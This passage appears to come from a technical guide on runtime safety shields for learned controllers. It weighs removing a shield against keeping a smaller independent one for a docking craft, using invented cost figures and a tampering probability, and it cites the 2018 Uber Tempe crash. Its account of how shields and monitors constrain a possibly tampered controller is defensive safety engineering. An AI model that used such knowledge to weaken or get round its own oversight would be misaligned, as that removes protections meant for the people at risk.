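The operator should switch the shield back on as soon as one of these changes happens, then investigate. Suppose a break-in at the supplier raises *p* from 0.1% to 2%. In the worked case, running without the shield would then add an expected loss of about $45,000 a month, while running with it costs about $17,000. A false alarm therefore costs less than waiting for proof. If engineers have physically removed the shield, the operator should stop the machine until they refit it or resolve the doubt.

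Before approving removal again, the operator should repeat whichever tests and checks the change affected. After retraining, the operator should repeat the whole sequence, although the simulated part may be largely automatic. The original decision should account for the cost of this work, so removal suits a controller that rarely changes. If the developer retrains the controller four times a year and each new approval costs $60,000, the approvals cost $240,000 a year, more than keeping the shield.

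### Keeping a smaller shield for the worst outcomes

Operators can remove just the part of the shield that enforces detailed limits and keep a simpler, independent shield that prevents only the worst outcomes.

For the docking craft, a smaller shield could measure distance and speed with its own sensor. It would calculate the distance needed to brake to 0.2 m/s at full reverse thrust, and take over when the craft's distance from the 20-metre line fell to twice that. For a 12 kg craft with one newton of thrust, ignoring the small orbital forces, it would act at 60 metres only if the craft were closing faster than about 1.8 m/s, compared with the full shield's limit of 0.32 m/s there. A competent controller would almost never trigger the smaller shield, but a tampered one that held full thrust throughout the approach would.

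Suppose this shield costs $50,000 a year, $150,000 less than the full shield, and reduces the yearly accident rate to 0.0003 with a clean controller and 0.01 with a tampered one. The table shows the yearly saving minus the added expected loss, compared with keeping the full shield.

| Chance of tampering | Full removal | Smaller shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$155,000 | +$140,000 |
| 0.1% | +$130,000 | +$140,000 |
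| 1% | −$94,500 | +$135,000 |

Full removal is better only if *p* is below about 0.06%, roughly a tenth of the break-even value when the only alternative was keeping the whole shield. Even then, it gains at most $15,000 a year. The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever a cheap shield can stop most of the damage a tampered controller might do. The operator no longer needs a precise estimate of *p*, because the result for the smaller shield hardly changes with it.

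The smaller shield has to be independent for this to work. ONRSR tells operators to look for a single failure that could disable several protections at once. A shared range finder, processor or set of training data could cause such a failure. The shield also needs an action it can always take. Carr and colleagues point out that a shield designed only to keep a machine out of bad states may end up blocking every action. The docking craft's shield avoids this by taking over while there is still room to brake. The operator should also test the controller with the smaller shield in place, since a controller can perform worse with a shield it did not train with.

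A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows the danger of removing such a protection without fully replacing it. In March 2018 a Volvo test vehicle running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and treated her as a new object each time, so it could not track her path. When it detected the danger, about a second before impact, a feature meant to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres held back the brakes.

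In draft testimony to the US Senate, NTSB (2019) criticised Uber for disabling Volvo's collision warning and braking without replacing all of their functions. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reports that investigators thought Volvo's system would probably have prevented the death. The radar interference was a valid reason to change the braking system, but an independent emergency brake with a different sensor might have avoided the interference and kept the protection.

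Full removal makes more sense when the shield itself causes accidents, as the autoclosure interlock did, and engineers can't correct the fault in a smaller version. It can also be reasonable when the worst possible accident would cost little and hurt nobody. For a machine that could kill someone or destroy something very expensive, the operator should first ask how small the remaining shield can be.
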